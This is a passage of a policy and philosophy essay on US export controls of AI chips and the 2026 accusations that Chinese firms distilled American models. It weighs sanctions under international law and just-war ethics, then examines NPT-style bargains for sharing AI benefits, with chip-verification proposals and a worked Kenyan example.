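In July 2026 a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the charge in a joint advisory to six companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that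 models read and write, since at least late 2024, and had got round regional restrictions by using middlemen called "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate but objected to its scale, its targets and the hidden access.

China's commerce ministry had already replied in July, when US officials were reportedly considering sanctions. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and amounted to "AI hegemony". The ministry also alleged a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

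As of mid-October 2026, BIS had put no company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping China's military modernisation. A government panel later approved the listing of DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The stated ground for listing DeepSeek was also help to China's armed forces and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

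Sanctions over distillation have supporters. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to list the companies involved and Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the practice. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report that included recommendations for penalizing "illicit extraction". Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a milder bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on resisting distillation.

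If BIS listed all six companies and this broke a US trade obligation to China, the US government would need the countermeasure defence. It would first have to identify a breach by China.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that the companies violated terms of use, but these are private contracts, and breaking one is not in itself a breach of international law. The most promising basis for a claim against China is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect trade secrets. China must provide that protection through its laws and courts, so the United States would have to show that those laws and courts had failed an American company. It would also have to show that the companies took a secret. An ordinary answer to a paying customer is hardly secret. The hidden reasoning that a model produces before it answers is more likely to qualify,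 and the agencies allege that some companies extracted that too.

Even if the United States proved a breach of this agreement, it could not simply retaliate. The International Law Commission notes that WTO members must bring such disputes to the WTO and get its authorisation before they suspend trade obligations in response. The United States could instead allege a breach of the commitment Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced in 2015, that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. But most lawyers regard that as a political promise, not a binding agreement.

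Attributing the distillation to the Chinese government is harder still. The agencies say it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but knowing about a company's conduct is different from ordering or controlling it. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that leading Chinese developers receive money from state investment funds and subsidised computing power, and that China's cabinet directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. This is evidence of state support for the industry, but not of instructions to distil American models.

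In its Nicaragua judgment, the Court refused to treat everything the contras did as an American act, despite American support for them, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in question. By the same standard, subsidies would not make China responsible for Moonshot's requests to Fable. China's knowledge of the requests could still matter, since a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. But the rights at stake belong mainly to American companies, which would normally have to try the Chinese courts before the United States could take up their claims.

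The United States could easily supply the demand and the notice. The September advisory was not the formal demand that Article 52 requires, because it made recommendations to American AI companies. The State Department could send a formal demand within a day, asking China to stop the distillation and compensate the companies. A listing would have the right aim if it ended when China complied, but not if it were designed to keep Chinese developers permanently behind.

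Proportionality would depend on the evidence of loss. An Entity Listing also covers goods and technology unrelated to distillation. The companies' own defences are a milder and apparently effective remedy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited a person familiar with Z.AI's plans who said that better safeguards at American companies had helped delay its next flagship model.

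BIS can reverse a listing by removing the company from the list, but the company cannot recover the time it lost. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that it expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Such a delay might be permissible, because the duty to choose reversible measures applies only as far as possible, but it would be a heavy loss in a field where models quickly become outdated.

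So the case fails on present evidence, mainly because the agencies have identified neither an international obligation that China broke nor a government order to the companies. Proof that a ministry had directed the campaigns would establish government direction, but the agencies would still need to identify an obligation that China broke.

### The reply from retorsion and the EU's attempt at a rule

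American officials may well consider the common-rule view irrelevant. If no treaty obliges the United States to supply a company, listing it is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that needs no excuse. The International Law Commission gives embargoes as an example of retorsion. This argument is right about current law, apart from the disputed limits on economic intervention and on rules that apply abroad. The common-rule view therefore has to be a proposal about what the law should be, or about when states should use a freedom the law gives them.

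The European Union has put a version of that proposal into its own law. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and Lithuanian exporters found that Chinese customs would no longer clear their goods. China denied that it was blocking trade for political reasons. The episode helped win support for the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023.

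The regulation defines economic coercion as the use or threat of a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. When deciding whether a measure qualifies, the EU must consider whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern and whether that country first seriously tried to settle the matter by negotiation or in court. The European Commission investigates and hears the other government, and the member states decide by qualified majority whether there was coercion. If they find that there was, the EU asks the other country to stop. If talks fail, the EU may respond with tariffs, export restrictions or limits on investment, but the response must be proportionate to the harm and must end when the coercion ends.

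This procedure includes most of the countermeasure test and shares its weak point. The EU's response may break its trade obligations, which is lawful only if the coercion itself breached international law. After the Nicaragua ruling on economic pressure, that will often be open to dispute.

The EU's definition also fits the chip controls poorly, because it requires a demand. If the United States threatened to block a Dutch company's sales unless the Netherlands adopted export controls of its own, the threat would come close to meeting the definition. A ban imposed without any demand would fall outside it, even if it did far more damage. Rules written this way would require less justification from a government that wants to cripple a rival's industry than from one that offers to lift its measures in return for better behaviour.

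The EU still decides for itself whether another country has coerced it. But it has to hear from that country first, whereas BIS can put a company on the Entity List without telling the company beforehand.

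## The view that sanctions must pass the moral tests applied to war

The UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s met most of the common-rule view's demands, since the Security Council imposed it after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But most of the Iraqis who suffered under it had no say in the invasion. Some philosophers concluded that proper procedure between governments is not enough to justify sanctions. They argue that sanctions can hurt people as badly as fighting does, so a government that imposes them should have to pass the moral tests for going to war.

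These tests come from just war theory, which grew out of medieval Christian thought and still shapes the law of war. In *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, Pierce (1996) used the theory to challenge the idea that economic pressure is always morally better than force. One of his cases was Haiti, which came under an embargo after its army overthrew the elected president in 1991. Pierce argued that sanctions greatly harm civilians and that a small military operation is sometimes preferable.

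The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* describes how Pierce and later writers adapted the tests:

1. The state needs a just cause. For war, this means an attack that is under way or imminent, or human rights abuses on an extreme scale.
2. A legitimate authority, normally a government, must take the decision.
3. The government must really be pursuing the just cause and not using it as a pretext.
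4. War must be a last resort. Sanctions obviously come before war, so the government need only have tried milder measures first, unless they were bound to fail.
5. The sanctions must have a reasonable chance of success.
6. The harm must not be out of proportion to the good. Harm to anyone counts, including the sanctioning state's own citizens, but the only good that counts is achieving the just cause. (The legal test for countermeasures looks mainly at the earlier injury instead.)
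7. The sanctions must spare the innocent. For Pierce, the government may target those who planned the objectionable policy or are carrying it out.

On the strict version, a sanction that fails any one of these tests is wrong.

The chip controls are hard to justify under the first test, because it rules out action against an attack that is not imminent, and the controls rest on a forecast. Some writers relax this test. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified?* suggests that some causes that would not justify war can justify sanctions.

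Chip controls can pass the fifth test more easily than the record of sanctions suggests. The largest study found that sanctions achieved their stated aims about a third of the time, and the political scientist Robert Pape thought the true figure was nearer 5 per cent. But most of those sanctions were meant to change a government's mind, whereas a chip control succeeds if the buyer can't get the chip elsewhere.

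### The siege objection

In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, Joy Gordon (1999) compared sanctions on a whole economy to a siege. An army that besieges a city cuts off its food, water and fuel. The commanders and soldiers inside take most of what is left, and the very young, the old and the sick die first. Gordon argued that a broad embargo works much the same way, because rulers protect themselves and pass the shortages on to everyone else.

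Defenders of sanctions can answer that this suffering is a side effect. Just war theory's doctrine of double effect permits an act that foreseeably harms the innocent if the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it, and if the reason for acting is weighty enough. Bombing an ammunition factory can meet these conditions even if people living nearby are killed, since the raid would have worked even if they had survived. Gordon replied that an embargo meant to turn people against their rulers can't meet them, because it fails unless it damages the economy, which makes the damage the means.

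Gordon also thought the Iraq embargo disproportionate, citing an estimate that it had killed 237,000 children under five. That figure is now doubtful, because the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated the best-known survey of child deaths, and that child mortality had not risen greatly. If they are right, the argument from proportionality is much weaker, but the argument about using civilians as a means is unaffected.

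By 1999 the main charge against Iraq was that it had the means to make chemical and biological weapons, which any country with a pharmaceutical industry has. Gordon doubted that this was a just cause, because she held that a just cause must be "actual, not only possible". The same doubt applies to AI chips, where the path to harm is longer because someone has to train a model on the chips, use the model to design a weapon, build the weapon and then use it. But the chip controls may need a weaker justification than the Iraq embargo, because they withhold the item that might be misused, whereas the embargo stopped ordinary trade because of what Iraq might make.

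### Pattison's alternatives and Fabre's right to trade

James Pattison, a political theorist at the University of Manchester, argued in *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) that sanctions can be better than either war or doing nothing, partly because they are likely to spread the unavoidable harm more fairly. He also noted that Gordon does not press her objection about using people as a means when the sanctions are meant to save innocent lives. With this exception, he thinks, her objection adds very little, because sanctions that harm innocent people without saving others would usually fail the proportionality test anyway.

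In *The Alternatives to War*, a 2018 Ethics & International Affairs interview, Pattison reduced his method to asking whether a measure is better than not taking it and whether it is better than the other measures available. He gives most weight to whether a measure works, and he treats arms embargoes separately from economic sanctions.

His approach suits a policy debate, but the answer depends heavily on which alternatives one considers. If the only alternative to chip controls were a war with China, almost any control would pass. To pass in practice, a general ban has to do better than the realistic alternatives, which include narrower controls, inspections of how buyers use their chips, and talks on military AI.

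Fabre (2018), in *Economic Statecraft*, holds that people have a presumptive right to trade with one another, including across borders, so a government needs a reason to stop them. The reason she gives is the protection of human rights. In her view, nobody has a right to sell a regime the oil or munitions it uses against its people, and the regime has no right to buy them.

Most people affected by sanctions are neither the regime nor its suppliers. According to Hecht (2020), in a review also called *Economic Statecraft*, Fabre thinks some of them have to bear a cost because they owe the victims help or reparation. A government may impose costs on those who owe nothing only if doing so is the lesser evil. Fabre would also allow a government to restrict trade between foreigners, since she thinks human rights can outweigh another state's jurisdiction. This would support using the foreign direct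 product rule against police surveillance in Xinjiang, but not using it just to keep a technological lead.

A government often can't tell in advance whether sanctions will do more harm than good. Fabre says that when it can't, it should lean against imposing them, because doing harm is normally worse than failing to prevent it. Christian Barry, in his review of Fabre's book for *Mind*, infers that her approach would condemn many existing sanctions on dual-use goods such as oil, and the same reasoning would apply to AI chips.

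Barry also makes an objection that helps defenders of the controls. A government that lets its companies trade with an abusive regime contributes to its abuses, because the trade helps sustain the regime. On this view, if an American company sells chips to a police force that uses them to track Uyghurs, the United States has contributed to that abuse. Doubt about the effects would then count against selling as well as refusing to sell. I think Barry is right about sales of this sort, but the argument is weak when the buyer is a car maker.

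### Whether narrower sanctions pass

After Iraq, governments turned to targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes. Gordon had set these aside in 1999, saying that measures confined to leaders did not raise the same ethical problems. But her *Smart Sanctions Revisited* (2011) found considerable difficulties with every type.

Bryan Early and Marcus Schulzke go further in *Still Unjust, Just in Different Ways* (2019). They hold sanctions to the same standard as military force, so that a state may use them only in defence against an aggressor. They conclude that targeted sanctions still fall short of this standard and doubt that many would ever meet it. The arms embargo on Yugoslavia in the 1990s, for example, was narrow in that it covered only weapons, but it kept Bosnian Muslims from arming themselves against Bosnian Serb forces that were committing genocide.

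*Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024), by Alejandra Marinovic and others, reaches a more favourable conclusion about sanctions on particular individuals and sanctions on goods that help a government violate human rights. It argues that both kinds are proportionate and spare the innocent, though there is too little evidence to say whether they work. A ban on selling chips for police surveillance resembles the second kind, but a ban on selling them to a whole country does not.

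*Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (Millar and Tilahun, 2026) addresses sanctions whose effects spread beyond their formal targets. A government may sanction only a few banks, but if those banks handle most of a country's payments, the whole economy suffers. Other banks and shipping companies often refuse even permitted business because they fear a fine. A chip distributor has a similar reason to turn away a Chinese hospital rather than pay lawyers to find out whether the sale is legal.

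They propose a treaty that would automatically exempt food, medicine and other basic needs, and forbid measures that foreseeably wreck a country's currency, public utilities or health funding. Governments would have to assess the effects on civilians before imposing sanctions that threaten such things, and again at regular intervals. An independent committee could hear complaints and recommend changes. No such treaty exists, and the states that impose the most sanctions have the least reason to sign one. Still, a government could assess its own sanctions without waiting for the others.

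### Withholding a new good

Most of this debate is about countries that lost things they already depended on. David Hendrickson, in *The democratist crusade*, observed that measures people call sanctions can either withdraw aid or inflict injury. Stopping food from reaching a city is plainly an injury, but it is much less clear that a hospital is injured when it can't buy a chip it has never owned.

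Gordon's account of hardship supports this distinction. She noted that taking $1,000 from a comfortable family is a nuisance, while taking it from a poor one may leave it without heating for the winter. A country denied advanced AI still has a great deal if it keeps its farms, power stations and older chips. Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, whom Gordon was answering, proposed a rule that such a denial could more easily meet. Their rule allows sanctions to make civilian life worse for a time, as long as people keep their food, medicine and shelter and suffer no grave and irreversible harm.

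But their rule assumes that the hardship will end, and the chip controls have no end date. A new treatment stops being a luxury once it becomes ordinary medicine. If AI improves diagnosis and drug discovery as much as its developers hope, a country that stays years behind will have patients who die of illnesses that doctors elsewhere can treat, and Gordon's point that deprivation can kill slowly will apply to them.

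Supporters of the controls therefore can't easily argue both that AI will transform warfare and that civilians lose little by going without it. Their best reply is that a country can get the benefits without the restricted chips. China can buy a drug that an American company discovered with AI, and its doctors can use medical software that runs on weaker chips. This is a fair answer for medicine, provided the drugs are for sale at a price patients can afford. It is less convincing for economic growth, since a country that buys finished products does not acquire the industries that make them.

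### A weapons laboratory, a hospital network and a whole country

Pierce, Gordon, Pattison, Fabre, and Early and Schulzke published the works discussed here before the chip controls began in 2022. Millar and Tilahun wrote later, but about sanctions in general. The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from each writer's principles.

| Writer | Chips for a weapons laboratory | Chips for a hospital network | Denial to a whole country |
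|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce | May refuse if the laboratory is carrying out an objectionable policy | Wrong to refuse | Wrong |
| Gordon | Outside the siege objection | Wrong if patients lose care they need | Wrong if civilian losses are the means, or if basic needs go unmet |
| Pattison | May refuse if this works better than the alternatives | Hard to justify for a small gain in security | Depends on the effects and the alternatives |
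| Fabre | May refuse on strong evidence that the weapons will violate rights | Wrong without evidence of misuse | Usually wrong, unless it is the lesser evil |
| Early and Schulzke | May refuse only in defence against an aggressor | Wrong | Wrong |
| Millar and Tilahun | May refuse | Should be exempt | Needs exemptions and regular assessment |

If a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory ordered a thousand H100s, nearly everyone would let the United States refuse the order, on which no patient or schoolchild depends. But under the strictest version of the war analogy, a refusal that fails even one test is wrong. This refusal has no just cause, because China is not attacking anyone with nuclear weapons. The laboratory might also get the chips from smugglers, in which case the refusal has little chance of success. The United States would therefore have to make the sale.

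That absurd conclusion suggests that the strict analogy is a mistake for refusals of this kind. The tests for war are demanding because killing people is normally wrong, whereas declining to sell them something normally isn't, even if the danger is years away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article raises a similar doubt about arms embargoes, asking why a measure meant to prevent a war should have to meet the conditions for starting one.

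Now suppose the order comes from a hospital network in Chengdu that wants the chips to read scans and search for new drugs. A refusal would hurt patients, and most of the verdicts change. But the chips are the same, and the network could resell them or lend computing time to the army. Some large Chinese hospitals belong to the army and also treat civilians. Fabre would want strong evidence of misuse before blocking the sale, while a US official might think a plausible risk was enough. Milder options include selling fewer chips, inspecting how the network uses them, or renting it computing time that the supplier can monitor. If one of these would work, a flat refusal fails the fourth test.

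Denying chips to a whole country affects both military and civilian buyers, so the moral case for doing it depends heavily on whether the civilian losses are a side effect. Applied to the chip controls, Gordon's question about the ammunition factory is whether the US government would consider the controls a success if China's armed forces gained nothing from AI while its hospitals and car makers flourished.

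The same control could pass or fail this test depending on the reasons for imposing it. Amodei said he wanted only to prevent military dominance, so for him the harm to civilians is a side effect and the control should pass. For the officials who in 2022 wanted to keep advanced chips from China's broader economy, a weaker civilian economy was part of the plan, so the control would fail.

Harm caused as a side effect must still be proportionate, which depends on the controls' actual effects. Michael Walzer, whose account of double effect most writers on sanctions follow, adds that those who cause the harm must try to reduce it, even if they take on some burden or risk by doing so. For the United States, this would mean paying for inspections and accepting some risk of diversion so that hospitals could buy chips. A control that treated every Chinese buyer alike would not meet Walzer's condition,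 even if its purpose were entirely military.

### Dependence on one government's decisions

An exemption for hospitals would prevent much of the harm, but the hospitals would still depend on officials in Washington. Philosophers in the republican tradition, among them Philip Pettit, call this domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere with him at will, as a slave is even when his master is kind and never interferes. By the same reasoning, a country loses some of its freedom when its hospitals and banks run on chips that a foreign government can withhold, even before any are withheld.

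None of the seven tests addresses this directly, because they all apply to measures that someone has taken or is about to take. Fabre comes closer. As Barry explains, she thinks people have a right to the resources they need to live as independently as possible, and a supply that someone else can stop at any time does not give them that.

Sanctioning states are usually much more powerful than their targets. According to figures in Ethics & International Affairs, the sanctioning state's economy was more than ten times larger than its target's in 80 per cent of cases over the last century, and more than a hundred times larger in half of them. China is a clear exception, and its control of rare earths gives it some leverage. The objection is stronger coming from Kenya or Vietnam.

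Millar and Tilahun propose that whoever controls systems the world economy relies on, such as financial infrastructure, civil aviation, internet cables and shipping lanes, should keep them politically neutral. Complete neutrality on advanced chips would require the United States to supply weapons laboratories too, which is a good reason to keep chips off the list. One could still argue that they belong on it because so few companies can design or make them.

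The objection also counts against some measures that look generous. A country that can buy as many American chips as it likes under licences, or rent them from an American data centre, may build its whole economy on a supply it doesn't control, whereas a ban gives it a strong reason to develop its own chips and may leave it less dependent. So a government that loosens a ban by issuing licences may reduce the harm to civilians while increasing its power over them. It could limit that power by publishing its criteria and promising to withdraw a licence only for a stated breach, after a hearing. US regulations currently allow BIS to suspend or revoke any export licence without notice.

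## The view that those denied AI technology are owed safety duties and benefits in return

Holding a hearing before BIS revokes a licence would help a country that has a licence, but not one that never gets one. Another view is that a government that withholds advanced AI owes it to those who go without to keep its own AI from harming them and to give them a share of what AI produces. Supporters of this view care less about whether the buyer did something wrong than about what the buyer gets in exchange.

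Supporters of this view take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their model. Since 1970, nearly every country has accepted a permanent disadvantage in nuclear weapons under the treaty, which promised them something in return.

### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country that joins does so as a non-nuclear state.

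Under Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them, and the other members promise not to make or accept them. Under Article III, the non-nuclear states also open all their nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III also includes an export control that bars all members from supplying a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material is open to inspection.

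The non-nuclear states get two things in return. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Nuclear inspection is a large undertaking. By mid-2025, the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states that allow it to inspect, known as safeguards agreements. In 2023, it carried out 3,136 checks at nuclear sites and other locations, spending 14,302 days in the field, and kept 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities.

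The right to peaceful use under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is limited. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) explains that several countries proposed amendments obliging suppliers to provide fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States said that the treaty's "fullest possible exchange" would not override its export controls. Supplier countries later formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines restrict exports more than the treaty does. They are strictest on enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

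Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, thinks the bargain has still delivered a lot. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. That increase left spending about 50 per cent higher than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. He finds little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. Many developing countries disagree. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents about 120 of them, complained at the treaty's 2026 review conference of "undue restrictions" on peaceful exports. In an earlier paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Treaty argued that accepting full inspection gives enough assurance, so suppliers should stop restricting what a country buys once it has done so.

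Any similar bargain over AI would also have to settle whether passing an inspection gives a country the right to buy the technology or only the chance to apply for it.

### Chips for Peace

The best-known proposal for such a bargain takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the UN. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed an agreement that the United States and its democratic allies would lead but most states could join. Its members would make three commitments:

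1. They would regulate frontier AI in their own territory, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks.
2. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would pay for programmes to spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South.
3. They would jointly keep high-risk AI from non-members, using export controls on chips and cloud computing among other tools.

Each commitment supports the others. Safety rules cost money and slow companies down, so the benefits compensate countries for accepting them. The export controls stop a country from overtaking those that follow the rules by staying outside and ignoring them. A central organisation would write the standards, members would put them into national law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing its supply of chips and models.

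The first commitment most distinguishes this arrangement from an ordinary agreement among suppliers. If someone used an American model to engineer a virus, the outbreak would spread beyond the US. A country that has agreed to go without frontier AI therefore has a strong claim to a say in how safely others build it.

The United States could in principle be expelled too, which would hurt it because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. But it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off American companies when it relies on American support for its defence.

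O'Keefe acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the nuclear material he compares them to. A country that gives up advanced chips loses a tool for most of its economy, so the other parties to the bargain owe it more than they would owe a country that gave up highly enriched uranium, which has little use besides making bombs.

### Export controls as the enforcement arm

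Later proposals define the role of export controls more precisely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, as the IAEA does. Belfield thinks chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

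*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a body under the G7, the OECD or the UN set the rules and that national agencies issue the licences. The quantities allowed would reflect countries' development needs as well as safety. Officials would therefore consider a poor country's needs when deciding on its order, rather than leaving them to a later aid programme.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the strictest draft. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, and a technical body would track every sale. They could not expect approval to buy chip-making machines, which, like enrichment plants, free a country from needing a supplier. On finished chips, the draft promises members more than Article IV does, since a presumption of approval is close to a right to buy.

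It is less certain that members could rely on each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways to check compliance. Members could, for example, keep a shared list of countries subject to export controls on AI chips and their main components. A seller would, in effect, need a licence from an international authority. But a country could import chips for ten years, then leave and keep them, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to protect such an arrangement against a member that later decided to break it.

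Scher and Thiergart also think verification is easier if fewer countries have large numbers of chips, because fewer governments then have to let inspectors in. This disadvantages the countries left without chips, but Scher and Thiergart reply that people can use computing power without having it nearby, as cloud customers already do.

### What the benefits would be

O'Keefe would let receiving countries choose from cheaper access to frontier models, help adapting the models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for their own experts, or cash. He wants these countries to lead the drafting of the terms, partly because some in the Global South feel that nuclear assistance fell short of what was promised.

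He also warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave. Suppliers can guard against this by offering access to a model while keeping the chips and weights at home, though the benefits that are safest for the supplier also make the recipient most dependent on it.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic exposed that dependence. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the company's two newest models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. So that these countries don't rely on guarantees alone, they also recommend running models on local computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbours. They think only a handful of states could train frontier models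 at the leaders' pace.

Any guarantee would have to come from the US government, because Anthropic had to obey the government whatever it had promised its customers. The government could agree to a notice period and let existing users keep their access while an independent panel heard any dispute. It would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and the June order shows that it might use one readily.

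Apart from fairness, sharing benefits could also make AI use easier to monitor. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres run by a provider. Only 30 countries had a region with GPUs, and the United States and China had nearly as many of these regions as the rest of the world combined. Gomes argues that people who cannot get access legally turn to smugglers, offshore providers and models they can run unsupervised. If governments offered them affordable access in monitored data centres, more of this use could be checked.

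Recipients may still suspect the motive. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. According to Goodman, some governments saw this as an attempt to take away their right to the technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has similarly recommended that the US government help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. A country could reasonably accept such an offer, but it should understand that the offer is designed to keep it a customer.

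### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose Kenya orders 10,000 H100s for a national data centre. It wants to read hospital scans, forecast harvests and run a tutoring service in Swahili. The United States blocks the sale because it fears that a Chinese company would rent most of the chips.

The order would not let Kenya catch up with the leading American companies, but a tenant could use the chips to train a powerful model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, a plausible figure for training, the cluster does about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which the cluster could do in about two months. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield says governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny, would take nearly ten months.

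On the bargain view, the United States cannot refuse Kenya the chips without offering something in return. It could offer the use of an equal number of chips in a data centre abroad, at no more than Kenya would have paid to run its own. It would also offer help with Swahili, training for Kenyan engineers and the kind of guarantee described above. Kenya would have to show who was using the service, but would not have to account for any chips.

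This would cover the scans, the harvests and the tutoring. Kenya would still lack a data centre of its own, and might reasonably prefer to buy the chips and accept conditions. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe three kinds of checks that they think governments could introduce in about a year. Combined with methods from Scher and Thiergart's survey, they would require something like this:

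| What Kenya would have to prove | How it could prove it |
|---|---|
| The chips are still in the data centre | Register each chip's identity, let inspectors count the chips, and install cameras |
| The owner and the tenants are who they say they are | Disclose who owns the data centre and who rents computing time |
| Nobody is using the chips for a forbidden purpose | Keep records of the work, and let inspectors re-run a sample of it elsewhere |

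Re-running a sample may expose confidential code. Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding this by dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. Kenya's order would make about 78 groups. They could answer text questions for millions of people but would be very inefficient at training one large model together. But the slow connections may also rule out work with images, which the hospitals need. Kenya might have to exempt some groups and accept closer inspection of those.

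Honest buyers would gain from such checks too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the United States has restricted sales to some countries mainly because Chinese companies might get hold of the chips there. Many buyers in those countries would welcome a reliable way to prove they are complying.

BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out the checks. An international agency would suit the bargain better, since otherwise the country that wants to refuse the sale also decides whether the buyer has passed. If Kenya passed and the United States still refused both the sale and a fair substitute, the refusal would be unjustified on this view.

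### Whether the suppliers would keep their side

The nuclear precedent is discouraging for states that would rely on promises made in return for being denied AI technology. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Every nuclear-armed state is modernising its weapons, and several, including China, are building more. On this account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains legally binding but has lost legitimacy, because nuclear-armed states keep demanding restraint from states without nuclear weapons while showing little themselves.

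In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree on an outcome for the third time running. This failure is weaker evidence of a broken bargain than the arsenals are. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the chair then sought agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

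Defenders of the treaty reply that it worked anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits it and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Non-nuclear states gained from this as much as anyone. Brazil, for example, is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whatever the United States does. This reply applies less well to AI, because Brazil gains very little if Argentina's hospitals have no advanced chips.

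A better reply is to change the terms of the bargain. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no disarmament deadline or warhead target. An AI agreement could specify how much computing capacity the suppliers owe each year and have them pay into a fund before the restrictions began. This would be safer than relying on a threat to lift the restrictions if the suppliers stopped paying, because lifting them would endanger everyone if the technology really is dangerous.

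Safety duties are harder to secure in advance. Belfield's plan builds partly on a 2023 executive order that required American developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. O'Keefe adds that governments will find it harder to regulate AI they develop themselves than AI built by private companies, and that they may be lenient with companies they consider important to national security. If inspectors checked Kenya's data centre but accepted the Pentagon's assurances about its own, the bargain would repeat the NPT's inequality.

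### When a club becomes a cartel

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit supply, usually to keep prices high. A few countries that control the world's advanced chips and jointly decide who may buy them look rather like a cartel. The draft agreement on superintelligence would let its council cap the number of AI chips made each year, much as the oil exporters' group OPEC sets production quotas.

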